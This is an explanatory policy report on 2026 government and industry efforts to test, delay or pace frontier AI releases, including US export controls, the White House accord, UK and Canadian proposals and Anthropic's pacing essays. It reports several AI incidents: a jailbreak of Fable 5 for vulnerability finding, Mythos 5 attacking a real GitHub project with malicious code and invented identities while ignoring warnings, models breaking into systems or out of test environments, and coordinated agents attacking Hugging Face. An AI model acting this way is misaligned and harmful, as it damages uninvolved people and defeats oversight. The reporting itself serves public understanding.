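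The Commission has asked about incidents, safeguards, testing, monitoring and copyright, but there is no report of it asking a developer to postpone a model or justify a launch date. Virkkunen came closest in her October interview with dpa. She said that some of the executives' warnings could be marketing, whereas von der Leyen had taken them at their word. But she added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She was giving her opinion, and dpa's report does not connect it to any particular model.

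## The United States: a forced withdrawal and voluntary agreements

The European Commission can request that a developer withdraw a model, but there is no report that it has. The US government has no comparable statute, yet it held up three frontier models in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Both companies wanted their models out sooner.

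### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Mythos 5 was an update to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

The government's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, soon after the models' launch. It required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, before any foreign person could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites an analysis by a Washington think tank. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

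US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the letter covered foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the letter did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. Anthropic did so to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

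The letter cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, did not describe the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak that worked well enough on Fable 5 could have given any member of the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted users of Mythos. Gold identifies Amazon as the company that reported the problem. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

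Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills and which no tester had yet found. It conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if every developer had to do it.

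That argument is strong if Anthropic described the evidence correctly. Outsiders could not check whether it did, because the government shared the evidence with the company only verbally and did not publish it.

Company officials went to Washington to negotiate. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Restoring the more dangerous model first makes sense if the main worry was who had access. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day but still limited Mythos 5 to vetted American organisations.

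In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the letter also said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models".

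The mention of future releases could matter more than the 18 days, because it gives officials a reason to expect a conversation before each launch. The quoted terms, however, contain no waiting period and no test that a model must pass. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither he nor Anthropic said what had changed in the model, so it is hard to know whether the delay made anyone safer.

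The episode shows that the US government can get a leading American model taken off the market within hours, without a court order or published evidence. This power is strongest over companies with many foreign customers and employees, as all the leading developers have. It's less clear how far the power extends, because the dispute ended in talks and no court ruled on whether export law allows such an order against a commercial chatbot. A developer that could reliably restrict a model to Americans might have kept it on sale.

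The order was a weak way to slow AI development because Anthropic's American employees could still use the two models to build a successor.

The government already had a separate dispute with Anthropic. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge suspended the label while the case continued. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the June order may have been legitimate but argues that the administration's secrecy and record of targeting opponents leave little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

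### The executive order on voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for federal vetting of new models. He had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A draft from May would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30, according to a comparison by Tech Policy Press.

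The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined by their hacking ability. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explains in a summary that this is because such models can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex attacks with minimal human help. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark and set the score at which a model is covered. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, administers the benchmarks. Developers therefore have to ask officials whether a model is covered, whereas they can calculate for themselves whether they have passed the EU's computing threshold.

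A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not be covered. Other government tests partly fill this gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, already had voluntary agreements to check models for biological and chemical dangers before release, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expected the new system to build on that work. The center has since changed its name, and in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staff and leadership changes have affected its capacity.

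According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a participating developer works with officials to find out whether its model is covered, gives them access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and helps them choose those partners. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September, officials could have it from 2 August, and the public might wait until October. Several news reports instead place the 30 days before the public release.

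Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still be taking part. A developer that handed over a nearly finished model while completing its own tests might not have to delay its release.

Formally, a developer that declines faces no consequences. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before they go on sale. The White House later rejected that idea in a social media post, saying oversight of AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

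OpenAI's experience suggests that declining would not have been so simple. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It replaced the open launch with a limited preview, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The government's request therefore delayed general access by at least 12 days. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

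The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product is unlikely to refuse a request. OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. The think tank also claims that the administration was punishing companies for not complying, but this fits the Anthropic case less well, because Anthropic had let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which may worry developers more than a clear penalty for refusing.

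The order gave officials 60 days to design the testing system. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask what it contained. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through the process or whether officials keep to the 30 days.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, he and five other technology executives signed a one-page agreement with Trump at the White House. The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* covered how companies should check their own models.

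The others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Altman as OpenAI's signatory, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, published closer to the event, names Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

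The accord first makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

Under the first clause, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The clause mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The signatories also promised to keep their models from breaking into computer systems "in unintended ways", as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer. Because the clause covers training, it applies earlier in a model's development than most of the EU's rules.

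The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass audits that measured different things.

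The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This does not include judging whether a model is safe enough to release, so a company that faithfully applied a weak standard could satisfy its auditor.

Finally, an independent committee of each company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs. If an auditor found a week before a launch that a company's monitoring had missed the model's attempts to break out of its test environment, the committee would have to make sure the company fixed the fault. The quoted clauses do not require the company to delay the launch or the committee to tell the government.

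The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The accord has no legal force for now, but it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

The clauses quoted in The Western Journal do not mention pace, a release date or a waiting period, and the summaries in Business Standard and Hindustan Times report no such provision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei said at the meeting that AI carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

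### An administration opposed to slowing down

On the day he signed the accord, Trump said that the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. The Associated Press reports that he sees the industry as essential to competing with other countries and as a driver of the stock market. When reporters asked about safety, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

His vice president, JD Vance, had taken a similar position at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, saying the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In 2026 Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", but the accord they signed that September was voluntary. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to burden their competitors more than themselves.

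The White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation in March. The Associated Press lists its aims as protecting children, keeping electricity costs down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these would affect when a developer may release a frontier model.

The administration strongly opposed slowing AI, but it held up three models in June to keep hacking tools away from foreigners and criminals. An official can hold back a finished model for that reason and still want developers to build the next one as fast as they can. Officials presented even the end of the Anthropic dispute as strengthening "America's leadership in AI". Developers hoping for help with a general slowdown could therefore take little encouragement from the June interventions.

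### Congress after the midterms

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

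Officials now lack statutory power to stop a model, and several bills would give it to them. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Such an order would be much broader than the June order, which applied to foreigners' access. But the secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The narrow jailbreak that Anthropic described would probably not qualify, nor would a general concern that progress was too fast.

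Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophes. The bill is meant for emergencies and would not delay an ordinary launch.

The closest U.S. proposal to a pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. The bill's reach would depend on how it defines its terms. One criterion is the capacity to get into secured systems without permission, which some existing models have already shown, and another is the ability to speed up AI research. Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, reportedly plans another that would prohibit models capable of recursive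 self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These would let officials see what was happening inside a company before any release, but would not in themselves limit how fast the company moved.

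Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. The vote counts support this, since an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, so the party would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. It would need four Republican senators even to end debate on most bills.

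There is some Republican support. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is one of three leaders of a new AI safety caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members. The parties still have not agreed on what a final bill should include or whether Congress needs a special committee for AI. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, which may reveal more about the unpublished testing system.

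### What the states can do

State laws do not give officials an easy way to slow a release without federal action. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the act does not require developers to get official approval before a launch.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the developer would have been the first to judge that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's disclosure rules.

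Congress has also not decided whether a federal law should override state rules such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's draft would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The administration has been less friendly to state regulation. Pillsbury (2026) notes that its Justice Department joined xAI in a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A state that tried to delay a frontier model could expect similar opposition.

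## Britain, Canada and the search for an international agreement

Most frontier developers are American, and the US government does not want to slow them down. Other governments have little legal power over what happens inside these companies, so they have mostly asked for promises from the companies or from one another.

### The Seoul commitments

Developers made their most explicit promise to hold back dangerous models in May 2024, more than two years before governments took up the question of slowing releases. Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul that month and asked companies to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen signed at the time, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later.

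Each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it could reduce the risk. It also agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would test its models and what it would do as a model approached a threshold. It promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that it will not tolerate a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If tests show that a half-trained model can do this, the company may add filters that block such requests and continue developing the model. If the filters fail and nothing else works, it has promised to stop. This promise goes further than most of what governments asked for in 2026, because it covers development as well as release. But it does not slow a company whose models stay below the thresholds it has set.

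The companies have done fairly well at publishing their frameworks, which were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen had produced one by that spring, although xAI's was still a draft. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept the promise to stop. As under the EU's Code of Practice, each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has crossed them. It can also revise its framework, and the commitments give no government a right to inspect the results. Meta refused to sign the Code but signed the commitments in Seoul. It has therefore promised to stop if a risk becomes intolerable, though no regulator can enforce that promise.

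### Britain's voluntary tests

Britain's AI Security Institute gives the government some means of checking models itself. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in November 2023. That month he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to "deepen access" to their frontier models, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The institute, now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, relies on developers to submit their models and cannot postpone a launch.

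Sunak said he was relying on goodwill because laws take time and the government first had to know "exactly what you're legislating for". The institute's tests would help it find out. He accepted that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually (The Press and Journal's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*).

The Labour Party took office in 2024 after promising in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill. By mid-September 2026 it had not even published a consultation, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

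Britain has gained a lot from the voluntary arrangement. The institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, according to AP in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, and officials see foreign companies' models. Developers get skilled testing in return. In December 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with the institute to include basic safety research, according to a government press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*. But Britain has to stay on good terms with the companies, and perhaps with Washington too. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

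### Anthropic leaves Britain out

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

Anthropic did not publicly confirm its reasons. The closest it came was to say in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This suggests that Anthropic was waiting for the government's agreement. It had reason to be careful, because the June export order had covered the previous version of Mythos, and Anthropic had settled that dispute partly by agreeing to work with officials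 on future releases.

British officials worried that the decision was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to a Financial Times story cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In public, the Cabinet Office was milder, saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

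The Astra test makes it less likely that Washington was withholding every model with strong hacking skills from British testers, since OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "critical". But OpenAI had not faced an export ban on an earlier version of its model, so it may have felt freer to share Astra.

What Britain could do about this depends on the reason. If Anthropic was short of time or preferred not to submit the model, a British law requiring access might have changed its mind. If it was following American wishes, such a law would have forced it to disobey one of the two governments.

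Neither side said the dispute was about pace. A British test would have taken time, so skipping it can only have made the launch easier to schedule. British organisations did have to wait for the model, but that was because access to it was limited.

The two sides kept working together, and on 23 October they published a joint review of a July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, during a cybersecurity test (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The model submitted malicious code and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found that Mythos 5 often carried on after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos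 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These findings are useful for later models, but they came more than four months after Mythos 5 was launched.

### Pressure for a British law

In mid-September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused" and proposed a new law specific to AI. According to Mondaq, the law would cover AI systems from development through to use and apply to every company in the supply chain. It would also have an independent body oversee AI, strengthen people's protection from automated decisions, and give the AI Security Institute a basis in statute.

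A statutory basis would make it harder for a future government to close the institute quietly, but it would prevent a repeat of the Mythos 5.1 case only if Parliament also gave the institute a right to demand models. According to Mondaq's summary, the committee proposes no limit on how fast developers may proceed. OpenAI had already suggested something similar to the committee's proposal. It wanted AI-specific rules, with a central role for the institute, to replace Britain's sector-by-sector approach.

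A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes much further. Jones reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to watch for and limit systems that might lead to it. The ban would not apply to a training run in California, but it could affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

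The government itself asked developers for information. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September. His office said officials had told the heads of AI companies that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models (Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*). Officials also threatened to legislate if developers were not open enough, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Full visibility would have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier, but would not have delayed its release.

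### Burnham's call for a global pact

At the UN, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could bring countries together behind a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just gone further by demanding binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China endorsed that demand, as The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports.

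Britain did not sign either, although the supporters included Germany, Canada and Ireland. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, told Burnham that these countries were Britain's "natural allies". He thought the government was staying close to Washington partly because the AI Security Institute gave it special access to American models. Burnham answered that Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, would bring such initiatives together. Hours before Burnham's speech, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI.

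Burnham returned to the subject more urgently on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The institute's directors had sent him a letter the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read out its conclusion that, if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. The directors added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so recursive self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

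Although the directors are judging models that do not yet exist, their opinion deserves some weight because their staff test models before public release and, unlike developers, they do not sell them.

Burnham's own proposal is in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". It would have four parts, which he calls guardrails:

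- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

None of these sets a waiting period or a limit on what a model may be able to do. The guardrail on human control comes closest to slowing releases, because a developer might have to hold its model back until it could show that it was able to intervene. That depends on who judges the evidence, and Burnham has not said who would. In a stronger statement on X, he said the world could not let technology cross the line into self-improvement unchecked. Taken literally, that would mean stopping some research inside the companies until they had adequate controls, but his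 office's text contains no such request.

Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He had telephoned Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier to ask what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Altman within days. He did not publicly ask any of the developers to slow down.

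Hassabis replied on X the same day. He wrote that as AI development speeds up, human oversight and adaptive safety standards are essential for managing the risks and realising the benefits, and that he looked forward to working with governments to find the right balance. Two Chinese news reports give this account, 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) and IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Neither mentions a slower pace or a delayed model.

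This reply was easy for Hassabis to give because Burnham was asking for less than Hassabis had already endorsed. Hassabis had called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*), and in September he had publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's pretraining run on the day of Burnham's hearing, but AP, which covered both, did not describe the delay as a response to Burnham.

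The timetable is slow for what Burnham calls a "dangerous tipping point". G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after he spoke (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, where Britain takes over the presidency from the United States.

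Politico expected little to happen in Miami, according to a Greek summary of its analysis, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Britain would probably avoid any substantial move in front of Trump and begin private talks instead. Few people knew what form the compact would take. One senior figure familiar with the discussions spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing", the term for the countries that joined to support Ukraine. Such a coalition could agree on common tests without the United States or China, but it would struggle to change the pace of development because the companies that set it are in those two countries.

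### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Politico compares Burnham's plan to Gordon Brown's use of Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. That effort led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired the board from 2011 to 2018 and wants a similar body for AI.

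Carney called on other governments to create a global "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Solomon said the body would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

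The two descriptions are not quite consistent. The Financial Stability Board does not inspect individual banks, and its recommendations bind nobody until national authorities act on them. A board that tested each frontier model would need a large technical staff and a way to get access to the models. If the board could only make recommendations, a developer could release a model despite an unfavourable report unless its own government intervened, which for American developers would mean the Trump administration.

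The board's announced tasks do not include pacing. Its tests could still delay a release if governments made developers wait for the results, but in his published remarks Solomon does not say that they would, or make clear who would belong to the board. He has held talks with ministers from the G7 and the G20. Both groups include the United States, but only the G20 includes China.

On 3 December Solomon said the need for a board had become more urgent, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. When reporters asked whether the board was definitely going ahead, he replied, "We're working with our allies" (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

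Uuk reports that the campaign groups that urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act in full also asked them to back the Canadian board. No leading American developer is reported to have endorsed it, although Solomon has talked to Altman about the Hugging Face attack. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argued on a panel with Solomon in September against letting "a few companies in Silicon Valley" set the standard. He wanted a wider group involved and more attention to the technology "as it exists today". A board of governments might bring in that wider group, but one designed around the danger of future models would not give current technology the attention he wants.

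### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The EU had tried without success to interest Trump in global AI rules. It renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen thought working with Congress offered an opening, though it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Brussels officials complained that fierce competition was leading developers to release powerful models before anyone had tested them enough. More testing could delay releases, but the EU was asking other governments to agree on common rules rather than a common delay.

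A weakened Trump may not help the EU much, because the president still conducts foreign policy and a treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

On 1 December several EU ministers met in Brussels and called for closer international cooperation and a global agreement. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, said the EU should speak with one voice and start the process itself, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed placing external evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. Amodei's September plan also involved embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Such evaluators could see a model during training, when the European Commission's powers are weakest, but Hungary has not proposed giving them the authority to stop the work.

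The other ministers had different priorities. Anne Le Hénanff of France wanted Europe to help shape the safety rules, and Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia was concerned about AI propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland's Dariusz Standerski asked for more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks. Germany's Karsten Wildberger said that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers, which would be hard to reconcile with a slowdown unless only those developers had to slow down. The meeting followed a new essay in which Amodei again called for slower development. UA.News does not report any developer's response to the ministers.

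The United States and China have their own talks. Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The incident channel could help if an escaped American AI agent damaged Chinese systems and Beijing needed to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate, but it does not oblige either country to hold back a model. Any shared limit on pace would probably have to come from these two governments, since opponents of a slowdown in each country can point to the other's developers as a reason to continue.

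## Anthropic's answer: support for slower progress, and a delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. He also asked lawmakers to make every frontier developer slow down. There is no report of a government requesting the delay. Burnham had called Amodei two days before the announcement, but Anthropic had already told investors in October about a postponement, so the call cannot have caused it.

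At the start of the year the company had been moving in the opposite direction.

### From a conditional pledge to a first step alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

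The old condition concerned only Anthropic's safeguards, and the new one added rivals' progress. That probably made a pause much less likely because, according to Amodei, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

In early June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on how its own models were speeding up its research. The paper warned that a model able to design its successor on its own "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Scientific American, Anthropic planned to spend the following months bringing governments, researchers and rivals together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thought the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

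Anthropic was willing to slow down at that point only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a blog that has criticised the company all year, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

Amodei went a little further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because developers were using their models to build the next ones. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him that a large group of AI agents could work together towards something nobody had asked for. That attack did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over "the entire internet" by hijacking computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

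He had seen little sense in the 2023 call for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he had in mind: training and testing models more carefully, improving alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), studying what happens inside models, and developing better tests.

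Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would host embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to hosting evaluators. He thought the joint limits would need government support, partly because of competition law.

The evaluators were supposed to make later promises believable. They would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed to. Evaluators don't slow anything down, however, so in September Anthropic had not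 yet committed to moving any date.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had brought in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. thezvi welcomed this but thought the evaluators had less access than employees have, because developers also want to protect their trade secrets. If he is right, the evaluators may not see enough to confirm that a slowdown is real.

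### What Amodei asked lawmakers for

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers "an early outline" of a law for frontier developers, with five principles. Amodei addresses the outline to American lawmakers, although he presents pacing as a task for democratic governments in general.

A developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. The developer would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with regulators or independent evaluators. These duties would apply earlier than most of the EU's, which depend on a model reaching the European market.

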